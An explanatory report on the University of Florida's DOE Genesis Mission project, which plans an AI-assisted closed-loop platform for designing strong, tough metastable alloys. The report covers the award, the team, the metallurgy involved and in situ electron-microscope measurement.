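# The University of Florida's Genesis Mission project: an AI platform for designing stronger alloys

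## The July 2026 award and the team that won it

The University of Florida's Genesis Mission project is a plan for an artificial intelligence (AI) platform to help engineers design stronger metal alloys. On 22 July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) selected the plan for the first phase of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. The University of Florida (UF) leads the work. Its partners are the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company that makes electron microscopes.

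An alloy is a metal with other elements mixed into it, such as steel, which is iron with a little carbon. How much load an alloy can bear depends on the mixture and on how the atoms pack together, which can change when the metal heats up or bends. An electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light, can show this packing in great detail. In *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team*, the news story that introduced the project, the University of Florida says such experiments produce terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) of data that usually take weeks to analyze. By then the experiment is over, so researchers can't use the results to adjust it.

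The UF team wants AI to interpret the measurements while the metal is still deforming and compare them with physics simulations. The comparison would help choose what to try next. UF expects data interpretation to become more than 100 times faster. UF's account, from the week of the selection, describes a plan and contains no results.

### The official title in plain words

The list of selections that the Department of Energy (2026) posted on 22 July gives little more for each project than a title, a lead researcher and an address. UF's project is titled "Closed-Loop, Feedback-Driven Design of Metastable Metallic Alloys with Predictable Strength-Toughness via ...". The goal comes before "via" and the means after it. The title is dense even for a grant, but it is worth reading closely because UF's news story never mentions metastable alloys or uses the words "agentic" or "multimodal".

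A metastable alloy is a metal mixture whose atomic arrangement is not the most stable one and can change under load or heat. It is like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, which stays put until something pushes it out. In certain steels, small regions of the crystal switch to a different arrangement as a mechanical load stretches the metal, which can make the metal both stronger and more tolerant of damage. The switch also makes the alloy hard to study. Researchers have good reason to measure its structure during a test, because the structure they measured beforehand may no longer exist by the end.

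Strength here means the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently, and toughness is a material's resistance to the growth of a crack. The two properties often conflict. Hardening a steel, for example, raises the stress it can take before it bends permanently but tends to make it easier to crack. The title describes alloys in which the combination of strength and toughness is "predictable". That is a more modest aim than a record for either property, and outsiders could check it, because the team would have to state an alloy's strength and toughness before anyone tested them.

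UF's story adds heat resistance. In it, Douglas Spearot, the project's lead researcher, explains that jet engines use fuel more efficiently at higher temperatures, but need new materials to run that hot. The official title doesn't include temperature, so heat resistance looks more like a use the team hopes for than the quantity it has undertaken to predict.

Multimodal work combines different kinds of measurement, and "diffraction-chemistry" refers to the two combined here, diffraction and chemical composition. When a beam passes through a crystal, the regular rows of atoms scatter it in particular directions, and a camera records the resulting spots or rings, called a diffraction pattern. The spacing of the spots shows how far apart the atoms are, so the spots move when the crystal stretches. Chemical measurements show which elements are where.

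Spearot says the AI tool should give a "more real-time interpretation" of both kinds of data during in situ experiments, in which researchers load or heat the sample while the instrument is measuring it. UF's story does not name the microscope technique. The most likely candidate is 4D-STEM (four-dimensional scanning transmission electron microscopy), which records a full diffraction pattern at every point of a two-dimensional scan and produces data at about the rate UF describes. UF also mentions high-energy X-ray methods as a source of large datasets. X-rays produce diffraction patterns too, so the framework might eventually handle both electron microscope and X-ray data.

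In a closed loop, each result helps decide the next experiment or simulation. In rough outline, researchers would strain an alloy sample under the microscope and use software to work out from the raw patterns what the atoms did. A physics-based model, which predicts a material's behaviour from physical laws instead of fitting data alone, would simulate the same test. Where the two results disagreed, researchers would either correct the model or examine that spot more closely in the next experiment. Ravit Silverstein, who leads the project's experiments, describes the framework more loosely as taking the data, running it on the experimental and modelling sides, and trying "to get some sort of connection between the two".

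Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps with software tools or instruments, instead of answering one query. The word may not mean much in this title. At least thirty of the projects on the Department of Energy list have "agentic" in their titles, on subjects as different as fusion reactors and water forecasting, so applicants evidently thought it was a good word to use. The title doesn't make clear whether the AI will operate the microscope or only run a series of analysis programs while people handle the instrument.

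UF explains that "scalable" means the team intends the framework to be used later at DOE user facilities, the shared laboratories where outside scientists can apply for time on large instruments.

### The Genesis Mission and its first selections

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its stated aim is to double the country's research output by connecting the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI models and opening the result to researchers. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the White House leads the effort, which began at the Department of Energy (DOE) and now draws on more than 15 federal agencies. DOE matters most to a project like UF's because it built the shared computing platform and ran the competition that UF entered. Darío Gil,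 DOE's under secretary for science, is also the department's director for the mission, according to its *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

The White House release lists the design of materials with predictable functionality among its national challenges. DOE is to pursue it through closed-loop experiments that couple prediction, synthesis (making the material) and characterization (measuring it). UF's project title fits that description well, but the link is an inference because DOE's list does not match projects to challenges. The fit is also incomplete, since UF writes about experiments and modelling but does not mention making new alloys as a step in the loop.

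The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the competition in March 2026 to teams from national laboratories, industry and universities. They could apply for Phase I, a nine-month demonstration by a small team, or go straight to Phase II, a three-year project by a larger one. Phase I awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, and successful Phase I teams can compete for Phase II later. According to Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory in California that leads several of the projects, Phase I teams build research workflows that use AI and test whether these speed up discovery, improve predictions or produce new insight. DOE calls such a gain "AI advantage", and Phase I teams have to measure theirs.

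DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in eighteen. Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the number of applications at the Genesis Mission Summit in Washington on 22 July and said that over 400 people at DOE and its laboratories had evaluated them, as reported in Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission*. The low selection rate is a fair sign that reviewers thought well of UF's proposal, but it is not evidence that the platform will work, which Phase I is meant to test.

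In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), the Department of Energy broke down the selections by type of lead institution and separately counted all participating institutions.

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 13 |
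| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead very few projects. UF's project fits that pattern, since the university leads it and a company supports it.

All but one of the July selections appear to be Phase I projects, including UF's. The exception is Prometheus, a $60 million effort to design and run nuclear plants with AI, which Wright described as the first Phase II award. Gil told the summit that the other Phase II awards would follow in the fall. The American Nuclear Society pointed out in *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* that DOE gave no total dollar amount for the July selections. If each of the 277 apparent Phase I projects received an amount within the published range, the total would be roughly $139 million to $208 million.

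Several other projects on the list are similar to UF's. Ashley Bucsek at the University of Michigan leads a project on real-time interpretation of X-ray diffraction from materials under stress, which is nearly the same problem as UF's but uses a different beam. Stephanie Ribet's project at Berkeley Lab has "Closing the Loop" in its title and concerns complex concentrated alloys, which mix several elements in large shares instead of adding small amounts to one main metal. Ying Yang leads a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on structural alloys for fusion. DOE is therefore supporting more than one team working on AI and metals, and some of these groups may well compete with UF if they later apply for Phase II.

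DOE has since enlarged the programme. On 8 October 2026 it announced 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million together, and six more in Phase I. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives 297 as the total for the first year, and so does the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), a fact sheet from the following day. (The July and October figures add up to 296, one fewer.)

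One of the October additions is probably a catalysis project at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory under Dimosthenis Sokaras. It is absent from DOE's July list but appears in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which Brookhaven updated on 8 October to include newly announced work. The October documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the July ones used AI, but the programme is the same. UF's "one of 278" remains correct for the July round, but the total for the whole first year is 297.

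### Selection and funding

The University of Florida (UF) reported that the team "won a prestigious federal grant on Wednesday", and a photo caption on its materials science department's page said the three UF professors "were awarded" the grant that week. The Department of Energy (DOE), however, states on its July list that selection does not oblige it to make an award or pay anything. DOE repeats this in its press release and adds that it must negotiate with the applicants before it provides any money, and that it may end the negotiations and withdraw the selection for any reason.

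On 22 July UF won the right to negotiate for a grant, which doesn't by itself show that work has begun. The university's shorter version is understandable, since DOE itself wrote of "278 awards" in the main text of its press release and put the qualification at the end. Other institutions on the list described their selections in much the same way as UF. Such disclaimers are also standard in DOE funding announcements, so this one isn't a sign of trouble with UF's project.

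DOE's July list has no award amounts, partners or dates, and UF's July story has no amount or start date. The published range for Phase I shows roughly what UF can expect, but not what UF asked for or what DOE agreed to. Without a start date, the end of the nine months is also unknown. A signed award to a university should eventually appear in USAspending, the federal government's public database of grants and contracts. An entry there would be much better evidence than a press release from UF or DOE.

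### The team

Spearot is the only person DOE names for the project. He chairs UF's Department of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering and is the principal investigator, the researcher responsible to the funder for the work.

Silverstein is an assistant professor in UF's Department of Materials Science and Engineering. The university describes Silverstein as "a project lead" and as the leader of the experiments that supply the data. Yijia Gu, the third UF member of the team, is an assistant professor in the same department. The university does not say what Gu does on the project.

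The two UCSB researchers are Daniel Gianola, a professor, and Arda Genc. Genc wants to turn the electron microscope from a tool that generates large amounts of complex data into one that rapidly yields scientific insight. Gianola says the data now arrive faster than a scientist can make reasoned decisions about them. Their remarks suggest that UCSB brings expertise with the instruments, but UF does not say what either researcher will do or whether the experiments will take place in Florida, California or both.

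No one is named in the announcement as responsible for the simulations. Spearot and Gu are the most likely people to run the physics-based models, since Silverstein is responsible for the experiments and the two UCSB team members discuss microscopes. This is an inference by elimination, and Spearot and Gu's published work is a better guide to their roles than the announcement.

It is less clear who will build the AI. The three UF professors come from engineering and materials departments, and UF's story doesn't identify anyone as the team's machine-learning specialist. That need not be a weakness, since materials researchers have written their own machine-learning code for years, and in most university projects graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the programming without appearing in a press release. But the project's success depends on software, and the people UF presents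 are on the team for their knowledge of metals and microscopes.

Thermo Fisher Scientific is the industry partner. UF describes it as a large life sciences and clinical research company that is also a major manufacturer of electron microscopes, with a great interest in advanced materials. UF does not specify what the company will contribute. It might lend an instrument or engineers' time, or open up the software that controls the microscope. For a closed loop, the control software could matter most, because an outside program can steer a microscope only through the controls that the manufacturer makes available.

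UF names only UCSB and Thermo Fisher as its partners "for phase 1", which leaves room for others to join later. Its story also mentions bringing together universities, national laboratories and industry. That sentence comes right after a description of the project, but it makes more sense as a description of the Genesis Mission as a whole than as a sign that a national laboratory is on the team.

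### HiPerGator

UF team members will use HiPerGator, the university's supercomputer, to help process the data. A supercomputer splits a job among many processors that work at the same time. This suits microscope scans because software can analyse most of the diffraction patterns in a scan independently.

For example, a scan of 512 by 512 points, with a diffraction pattern of 256 by 256 pixels at each point and two bytes per pixel, would fill about 34 gigabytes. Thirty such scans would make about a terabyte. An in situ experiment repeats the scan as the load on the sample rises, so a single session can reach the volumes UF describes even without the chemical maps.

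To get answers while a test is running, the team would need fast data transfer as well as processing power. At 10 gigabits per second, sending one of these illustrative scans from the microscope to the supercomputer would take about half a minute, and a metal under load can change a good deal in that time. One common solution is to train an AI model on the supercomputer beforehand, then run it on a smaller computer beside the instrument. Another is to discard or compress data before sending it. UF does not say in its story which approach the team will take.

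The team may also be able to use large computers other than HiPerGator. DOE promises awardees access to the Genesis Mission Platform, which includes AI models, software for building AI agents, and computing time at the national laboratories and partner facilities.

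## The target: metastable alloys that are both strong and tough

The UF team wants alloys that are both strong and tough. These properties tend to conflict because both depend on how easily defects called dislocations move through the metal.

### Why strength and toughness conflict

A metal crystal is a stack of flat layers of atoms, and it bends permanently when the layers slide over one another. The slip starts in one area of a layer and spreads, like a wrinkle moving across a carpet. A dislocation is the line between the atoms that have slipped and those that haven't, as UC Santa Barbara's *Advancing Multiprincipal Alloys* explains.

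Most ways of strengthening a metal obstruct dislocations. Foreign atoms distort the layers, small particles of another compound pin the dislocations, and the boundaries between crystals stop them. The metal then withstands more stress before it starts to bend.

At the tip of a crack, however, moving dislocations are useful. The stress there is far higher than in the rest of the part because the load has to flow around the crack. If dislocations can move, the metal at the tip stretches and the tip becomes rounder, which spreads the stress over a larger area. If they can't, the stress rises until the atoms separate and the crack grows.

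Researchers at the Institute of Metal Research in China have turned this explanation into a formula that links strength to toughness. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Establish Quantitative Model for Strength-Fracture Toughness Trade-off in Metallic Materials* (2026), the formula matched measurements on a range of steels and titanium alloys, and a few tests are enough to draw the trade-off curve for a family of alloys. The formula assumes that the metal is uniform and that blunting is mainly what stops cracks. An alloy that changes its structure at the crack tip may not fit those assumptions.

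Engineers use a simple relation to work out when a crack becomes dangerous:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress on the part and a is the length of the crack (or half the length, if the crack lies entirely inside the metal). Y is a number, often close to 1, that depends on the shape of the part and the crack. K is the stress intensity, which describes how severe the stress is near the crack tip. The crack starts to grow when K reaches the material's toughness. Both are measured in MPa√m (megapascals times the square root of a metre).

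If Y = 1, an alloy with a toughness of 50 MPa√m under a stress of 500 MPa (about five tonnes of weight on every square centimetre) has a critical crack length, a, of (50/500)²/π = 0.0032 metres, or about 3.2 mm. A stronger alloy that carries 1,000 MPa but has a toughness of only 25 MPa√m has a critical crack length of about 0.2 mm. Doubling the stress and halving the toughness each make the critical crack four times shorter.

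Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a 3 mm crack in time, but they are much more likely to miss one of 0.2 mm, about the thickness of two sheets of paper. Extra strength alone is therefore often no use to a designer. *On the fracture toughness of advanced materials* points out that bridges, ships and nuclear pressure vessels are made of comparatively weak but tough materials.

### How a change of structure under load can help

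In an ordinary strong alloy, the obstacles to dislocations are there from the start. A metastable alloy can start with fewer obstacles and form more as it deforms, mostly where it deforms most.

Many of these alloys start out with a face-centred cubic (fcc) structure, in which the layers of atoms repeat in a pattern of three, ABCABC. In the hexagonal close-packed (hcp) structure, the same layers repeat in a pattern of two, ABAB. The two structures differ only by a small sideways shift of the layers, so when part of a dislocation passes through an fcc crystal, it can leave a layer in the wrong place. This is a stacking fault, and the energy needed to create it is the stacking-fault energy. When that energy is low, a load produces many faults.

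The resulting structure depends on where the faults fall. Faults on every second layer form a thin plate of hcp crystal, while faults on successive layers form a twin, a region in which the crystal is a mirror image of its surroundings. Other alloys change from fcc to body-centred cubic (bcc), the structure of pure iron at room temperature. Metallurgists call the hcp or bcc product martensite.

The new plates and twins add boundaries that dislocations cannot easily cross. The part of the metal that has stretched most therefore hardens most, and further stretching moves to softer parts nearby. This delays the point at which strain collects in one place and the metal thins and breaks. The two effects are called transformation-induced plasticity (TRIP) and twinning-induced plasticity (TWIP).

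*Dislocation mechanisms and 3D twin architectures generate exceptional strength-ductility-toughness combination* describes a network of twins that formed in CrCoNi, an alloy of chromium, cobalt and nickel, as researchers stretched it. The network blocked some dislocations, which made the alloy stronger. Others moved easily along the twin boundaries, so the metal could keep deforming, as it must at a crack tip.

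### What experiments have found

*Metastable high-entropy dual-phase alloys overcome the strength–ductility trade-off* (Li, Pradeep and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known demonstration. Designers of high-entropy alloys, which mix several elements in large shares, had mostly tried to keep them in one stable structure. Li and colleagues made theirs less stable on purpose by replacing manganese with iron. The alloy was entirely fcc at 45% or 40% manganese. At 30% manganese, with 50% iron, 10% cobalt and 10% chromium, about 28% of it turned into hcp on cooling, and the remaining fcc could still change under load.

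The team then stretched samples at room temperature and compared regions that had deformed by different amounts. The fcc share fell from 72% before deformation to 52% at a local strain of 10%, 27% at 30% and 16% at 65%. As the strain increased, twins also formed inside the hcp regions and hardened them further. The alloy was much stronger and much more stretchable than a related one that stayed fcc.

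Li and colleagues measured ductility, which is how far a metal stretches before it breaks, while the UF project aims for toughness. Ductile metals are often tough, but a tension test uses a smooth bar with no crack. The metal around a crack tip is pulled in three directions at once, and an alloy can behave quite differently there.

The evidence from toughness tests is more mixed. *On the relation between microstructure and impact toughness* (2025) compares several heat treatments of 3D-printed 17-4PH stainless steel. The treatment that left the largest amount of metastable austenite (the fcc form of steel) also gave the highest impact toughness, the energy a notched bar absorbs when a swinging hammer breaks it. Some of the austenite in the strained regions had changed to martensite, as expected if the change absorbed energy. But heat treatment also alters other features of a steel, so the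 result doesn't prove that the austenite made the steel tougher.

Extensive transformation to martensite doesn't guarantee a tougher metal. *Mechanical Behavior of a Medium-Entropy Fe65(CoNi)25Cr9.5C0.5 Alloy Produced by Selective Laser Melting* describes an iron-based alloy, 92% of which had become martensite after a tension test at 77 K (−196 °C). Its impact toughness was 430 kJ/m² at that temperature, compared with 660 kJ/m² at room temperature. The transformation may not have caused the drop, since cold makes many metals more brittle.

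The most detailed recent evidence comes from Cook, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing mechanisms toughen bcc binary and medium-entropy alloys at 20 K*. They tested a bcc alloy of 45% niobium, 25% tantalum, 15% titanium and 15% hafnium at 20 K (−253 °C), a temperature at which bcc metals are normally brittle. It began to deform permanently at about 939 MPa, and in two fracture tests its toughness averaged about 96.5 MPa√m. With Y = 1 and a stress equal to its full strength, the formula gives a critical crack of about 3.4 mm. That is slightly longer than for the first alloy in the example above, at nearly twice the stress. (The figure is rough, because the formula assumes that only a small zone around the crack deforms permanently.)

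In this alloy, twins and thin layers of another crystal structure, called the omega phase, formed first. Where they met the boundaries between crystals, they set off new dislocations instead of opening cracks. But the omega phase is brittle, and the three-way pull near a crack helps it form. Cook and colleagues call the titanium and hafnium that promote it a "double-edged sword". They also found that a simpler alloy of 70% niobium and 30% titanium was tougher still, at 170 MPa√m, with a strength of about 840 MPa, so the conflict between strength and toughness was milder but still present.

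Metastability can also help materials that start out much less ductile. *A New Ordered Transformation‐Induced Plasticity Enables Exceptional Strength and Ductility*, from September 2026, describes an alloy of titanium, zirconium, vanadium and aluminium from a strong but usually brittle class. Its designers made the structure less stable so that it could transform under stress. The alloy withstood more than 1,100 MPa and stretched by about 7%. That stretch is good for its class but far less than that of the ductile iron alloys.

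### Why the outcome is hard to predict

In *Fe-Based Medium-Entropy Alloys*, a review of iron-based alloys, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that the transformation helps when it is gradual and spread through the metal. If it happens too early or in too few places, the alloy uses up its fcc regions and has little left to harden with later. A designer therefore can't simply make an alloy as unstable as possible.

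Composition strongly affects this timing. Ma and colleagues discuss a series of alloys with 50% iron, 25% manganese and 15% chromium, in which the remaining 10% was nickel, cobalt or equal parts of both. The nickel version was entirely fcc and had the best balance of strength and ductility at 77 K. The cobalt version was already rich in hcp before loading and was less ductile.

The same alloy can deform differently at different temperatures. *FCC to BCC transformation-induced plasticity based on thermodynamic phase stability* covers alloys of vanadium, chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. Those with 10% or 20% cobalt deformed by slip at room temperature and by twinning at low temperature. Those with 30% or 35% cobalt transformed to bcc martensite at low temperature instead. At the same strain, the alloy with 30% cobalt was 47% bcc and the alloy with 35% cobalt was 86% bcc.

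Loading speed also affects how much martensite forms. *DanMAX*, a paper about an X-ray instrument for materials research, describes tests in which researchers stretched a metastable stainless steel at two speeds. When the steel began to thin, it was about 86% martensite at the slower speed and 26% at a speed a thousand times higher. Fast stretching heats the metal, and the heat raises the stacking-fault energy. A model trained only on slow tests could therefore be badly wrong about how an alloy responds to a sudden impact.

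Alloys with the same composition can behave differently in the same test if their atoms are arranged differently. In *Evidence for Distributed Fault Energetics and Their Impact on Deformation*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) made two samples of CrCoNi from one casting and heated both at 1,200 °C for 48 hours. They then quenched one in water, and kept the other at 1,000 °C for a further 120 hours before cooling it slowly. Earlier work had shown that this longer treatment produces a different local order, meaning a different pattern of which elements sit next to each other.

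After stretching, the quenched sample contained many thick twins and hcp layers. The slowly cooled one had thinner twins and short, broken stretches of hcp. The crystals were also oriented differently in the two samples, but Yin and colleagues argue that this should have favoured faults in the slowly cooled sample, which had fewer faults. Local order is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

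Their results also suggest that a single average can't describe such an alloy. The stacking faults they measured with 4D-STEM were from a few nanometres to about 260 nanometres wide. In their simulations, fault energy varied across one sample by about as much as the average differed between the two heat treatments. A chemical analysis of the whole alloy would miss this variation, which is a good reason for UF's plan to combine diffraction with chemical measurements at the nanoscale.

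Local order can have the opposite effect in other alloys. *Multi-scale Investigation of Chemical Short-Range Order and Dislocation Glide* (Zheng, Fey and colleagues, 2022) found, in simulations of two alloys that resist high temperatures, that more order smoothed the path of a dislocation, so the alloy hardened less.

### Jet engines and other hot places

The University of Florida names aerospace, energy and nuclear power as uses for the new materials, and these require different properties. A reactor part, for instance, has to withstand radiation, which knocks atoms out of place and creates new obstacles to dislocations. This makes the metal stronger but more brittle, so the conflict between strength and toughness gets worse over the part's years of service.

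Spearot argues for hotter jet engines because an engine can turn a larger share of heat into work when the gas driving it is hotter. The turbine blades are a major limit on that temperature. They usually consist of nickel-based superalloys, and manufacturers protect them with coatings and with cooling air from the engine's compressor. Diverting that air reduces the efficiency gain. An alloy that stayed strong at higher temperatures would need less cooling.

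Wang, Balbus and colleagues (2020) write in *Multiplicity of dislocation pathways in a refractory multiprincipal element alloy* that nickel superalloys often lose strength above 1,200 °C. Gianola, one of the two UCSB members of the UF team, led that work on refractory alloys, which are made of metals with very high melting points. Some of these alloys keep nearly the same strength from 600 to 1,000 °C. But many refractory alloys are brittle at room temperature, which makes them hard to shape and risky to use.

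Wang and colleagues stretched a tiny single crystal of an alloy of equal parts molybdenum, niobium and titanium in an electron microscope at room temperature. It started to deform permanently at 812 MPa. Dislocations in most bcc metals have few easy ways to move when cold, but the random mixture of atoms in this alloy gave them many, so the deformation spread evenly through the crystal. The finding helps explain how a refractory alloy can be both strong and workable, but the researchers didn't test the alloy's toughness or its behavior at high temperatures.

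Gianola and Fulin Wang also presented this research in a Thermo Fisher Scientific webinar, *Using Diffraction-contrast Electron Microscopy to Elucidate Dislocation Pathways*, so the UCSB group and the project's industry partner had a connection before the award. The team has not named its alloy system in UF's story or in the project's title on the Department of Energy list, so it is unclear whether the UF project will study refractory alloys. The molybdenum alloy also deformed through dislocations alone, with no change of crystal structure, so it isn't an example of what the title describes.

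Metastable alloys may not suit the hot parts of a jet engine. Li and colleagues' alloy is entirely fcc when hot, and the hcp structure appears only as it cools. Reheating it enough should turn the hcp back into fcc, and loading the hot metal would then probably produce little new hcp. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with the steel that formed less martensite when fast stretching warmed it. Long periods at high temperature also let atoms rearrange into more stable structures, some of them brittle. A turbine blade has to resist creep too, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, which strength and toughness don't measure.

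Metastability could still be useful in a hot engine if the team designed the alloy to transform at its working temperature, or if the transformation helped while the engine was cold. Engines start cold, when many refractory alloys are most likely to crack. A change of structure might make the alloy tough when cold, while something else made it strong when hot. All the stated temperatures for the transformation experiments described here are at or below room temperature, so the results offer little guide to how such an alloy would behave after repeated heating and cooling.

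## What the electron microscope measures while a sample deforms

The University of Florida has not named the technique it will use to measure alloys under load. 4D-STEM is the most likely choice for measuring diffraction. The university would probably use one of two kinds of spectroscopy to measure the chemistry.

The main evidence comes from Silverstein's research group, the ME2 Lab. Its web page, the University of Florida's *Microscopy*, mentions "massive 4D-STEM datasets" and names an FEI Themis Z electron microscope as the group's main instrument. The microscope has a 4D-STEM detector and equipment for both kinds of spectroscopy, according to the University of Florida Nanoscale Research Facility's *S/TEM*. In July 2025 the manufacturer Bruker trained the group to use a holder that can stretch samples inside this microscope, according to the ME2 Lab's *News from the Group* (2026). UF therefore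 had most of the equipment for such experiments a year before the award, though the team hasn't said that the project will use it.

The project's most likely subject is a refractory alloy, since researchers at both universities study these alloys. The University of Florida's *Research Overview* describes work on refractory alloys with "induced metastability", and one of Silverstein's students will give a talk on identifying metastable states in such alloys from their diffraction patterns. At UCSB, a researcher in Gianola's group uses in situ tests to study phase transformations in refractory alloys, according to UC Santa Barbara's *In situ / in operando Microscopy Methods and Applications*.

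### Preparing and loading the sample

Electrons can pass through only a very thin piece of metal, typically about 100 nanometres, or 500 layers of atoms, thick. *Rejuvenation as the origin of planar defects* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives a full example of making and testing such a sample. The study compared CrCoNi, the chromium-cobalt-nickel alloy discussed above, with pure nickel.

The team first thinned the metal by electropolishing, which dissolves the surface with an electric current. They cut out a small piece with a focused ion beam and fixed it to a push-to-pull device, a tiny frame on a chip that turns a push from a probe into a pull on the sample. Finally, they cut a notch into the sample to act as a crack.

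The ion beam can damage the crystal, so the final cuts must be made at low voltage. Genc and Silverstein (2025), in *Neural Object Detection for 4D-STEM*, cut a titanium-niobium alloy at 30 kilovolts and finished it at 5. *Deformation-induced amorphous complexion transitions elevate strength and ductility*, a 2026 paper on another alloy, gives 2 to 5 kilovolts for the final cuts. Yang and colleagues used a method to keep the ions away from the area under study.

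The researchers then loaded and unloaded the CrCoNi sample 1,000 times and scanned it at four stages. Before loading, the stacking faults near the notch were 17.5 nanometres long on average. They grew to 48.3 nanometres at the first peak load, shrank to 22 when the load came off and reached 67.1 after 1,000 cycles. In nickel, the faults barely grew. Scans taken only before and after the first cycle would have missed most of the change in CrCoNi, because the faults shrank again when the load came off.

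Yang and colleagues conclude that repeated slip destroyed the local order and made faults easier to form. Their simulations support this, but the microscope didn't measure the loss of order directly. The crack tip also became blunter in CrCoNi than in nickel, which is desirable in a tough alloy.

Researchers can also heat or cool the sample. *In situ 4D-STEM of the martensitic phase transformation in NiTi* describes strain maps of a nickel-titanium alloy as its crystal structure changed during cooling. The UF facility lists a cooling holder for the Themis but no heating holder, so the team would need to get one elsewhere for tests at jet-engine temperatures.

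### From a diffraction pattern to strain

In 4D-STEM, the microscope focuses the beam to a spot a few nanometres wide or less and records a diffraction pattern at every point. Minor (2025) points out in *In Situ 4D-STEM* that this helps researchers study events that can't be repeated exactly, such as an irreversible change of structure, because they get both the image and the diffraction from one test.

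Bragg's law relates the position of each spot to the distance between layers of atoms:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the electrons, d is the distance between the layers, and θ is half the angle through which the beam turns. Because the angles are small, the full angle is very nearly λ/d. At 300 kilovolts the wavelength is about 1.97 picometres (trillionths of a metre). Layers 0.2 nanometres (200 picometres) apart, a typical distance in metals, therefore turn the beam by 1.97/200 radians, which is about 9.9 milliradians or a little over half a degree.

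If a load pulls the layers 1% further apart, d becomes 0.202 nanometres and the angle falls to about 9.75 milliradians. The spot moves about 0.1 milliradian towards the centre of the pattern. Strain is the fractional change in spacing, so researchers calculate it by dividing the shift by the original angle.

The University of Florida Nanoscale Research Facility's *Electron microscope pixel array detector (EMPAD) Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) gives a field of view of 34.1 milliradians for one of the 300-kilovolt settings. The detector is 128 pixels across, so each pixel covers about 0.27 milliradians, and a strain of 1% moves the spot by less than half a pixel.

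Researchers can still measure the shift because each "spot" is a small disc that covers several pixels, and software can find its centre to a fraction of a pixel. In silicon, Genc and Silverstein measured strain with a precision of 0.05%, on a larger detector of 512 by 512 pixels. The precision would probably be worse in a deformed alloy, because silicon is a nearly perfect crystal, while dislocations in the alloy bend its layers and blur the discs. In Genc and Silverstein's maps, bending of the thin sample alone added false strains of 0.1% to 0.2%.

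The spot positions show only elastic strain, the part that disappears when the load comes off. In a bar permanently stretched by 20%, the layers keep nearly their original spacing because slip moves whole layers past one another. A strain map is therefore closer to a map of the remaining stress than of how far the metal has stretched. Yang and colleagues used strain maps this way at the notch and found that, over 1,000 cycles, the leftover tension ahead of the crack rose in nickel and fell in CrCoNi.

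The patterns also show the crystal structure, which matters most for a metastable alloy. Martensite produces a different arrangement of spots from the original crystal, twins add extra spots, and stacking faults add faint streaks between the spots. In the CrCoNi test, an ordinary microscope image of the same area showed almost none of the faults.

But each pattern combines the signal from everything the beam passes through in the sample. In a titanium-niobium sample 170 nanometres thick, Genc and Silverstein found places where small hcp particles overlapped the surrounding bcc metal, so the spots from both appeared together. A plate of martensite at an angle to the beam would look blurred in the same way.

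### Mapping the elements

Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS) identifies elements by the X-rays they emit. When a beam electron knocks an inner electron out of an atom, an outer electron drops into the gap, and the atom can release the energy as an X-ray. Each element has its own set of X-ray energies, so counting the X-rays by energy at each point maps the sample's composition.

Electron energy-loss spectroscopy (EELS) measures how much energy the beam electrons lose in the sample. When a beam electron knocks an inner electron out of an atom, the energy it loses depends on the element. A magnetic spectrometer sorts the electrons by energy. EELS works well for light elements such as oxygen and can show how atoms are bonded, but it needs a very thin sample. EDS is usually simpler for heavy metals.

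Knowing the composition also helps researchers interpret the diffraction patterns. Larger atoms are spaced farther apart even without a load, so a change in composition can look like strain. Genc and Silverstein's test sample had thin layers of silicon mixed with germanium, whose atoms are larger. They measured 13% germanium with EDS and used that to calculate a strain of at most 0.85% relative to pure silicon. The diffraction patterns gave about 0.8%. In an alloy under load, the same kind of calculation could help separate the effects of composition and load.

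Chemical and diffraction measurements need different beams. *Hierarchical Interdiffusion Kinetics in Nanoscale Ni/Al Multilayers*, a 2026 paper on nickel and aluminium layers, reports a current of 30 picoamperes for diffraction and 100 for chemical measurement by EELS on the same microscope. The EELS beam also converged at ten times the angle. A wide angle suits EELS because it puts more current into a small spot, but it makes the diffraction discs so large that they can overlap.

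UF's detector also limits the beam current, because it can measure only up to about 2 picoamperes per pixel. In the Themis's nanometre-probe mode, the angle from the beam's axis to its edge can be as small as 0.5 milliradians. At that angle and the camera setting described above, the undeflected beam covers about 11 pixels, which limits the total current to roughly 22 picoamperes. This is enough for diffraction but produces few X-rays.

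The X-rays leave the sample in all directions, and UF's EDS detector covers 0.7 of the 12.6 steradians in a full sphere, or about one-eighteenth. A newer detector at Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry covers more than 4 steradians and could collect the same number of X-rays in about a sixth of the time.

Even a good detector needs time to collect enough X-rays for a precise measurement. The random error in a count of N X-rays is about √N, so reducing it to 1% of the count requires about 10,000 X-rays, and halving that percentage requires four times as many. In *Understanding the atomically precise evolution of the miscibility*, a 2025 study of tungsten-copper particles, each EDS map combined 150 passes of the beam at 8 microseconds per point. With these settings, a map of 512 by 512 points would take more than five minutes.

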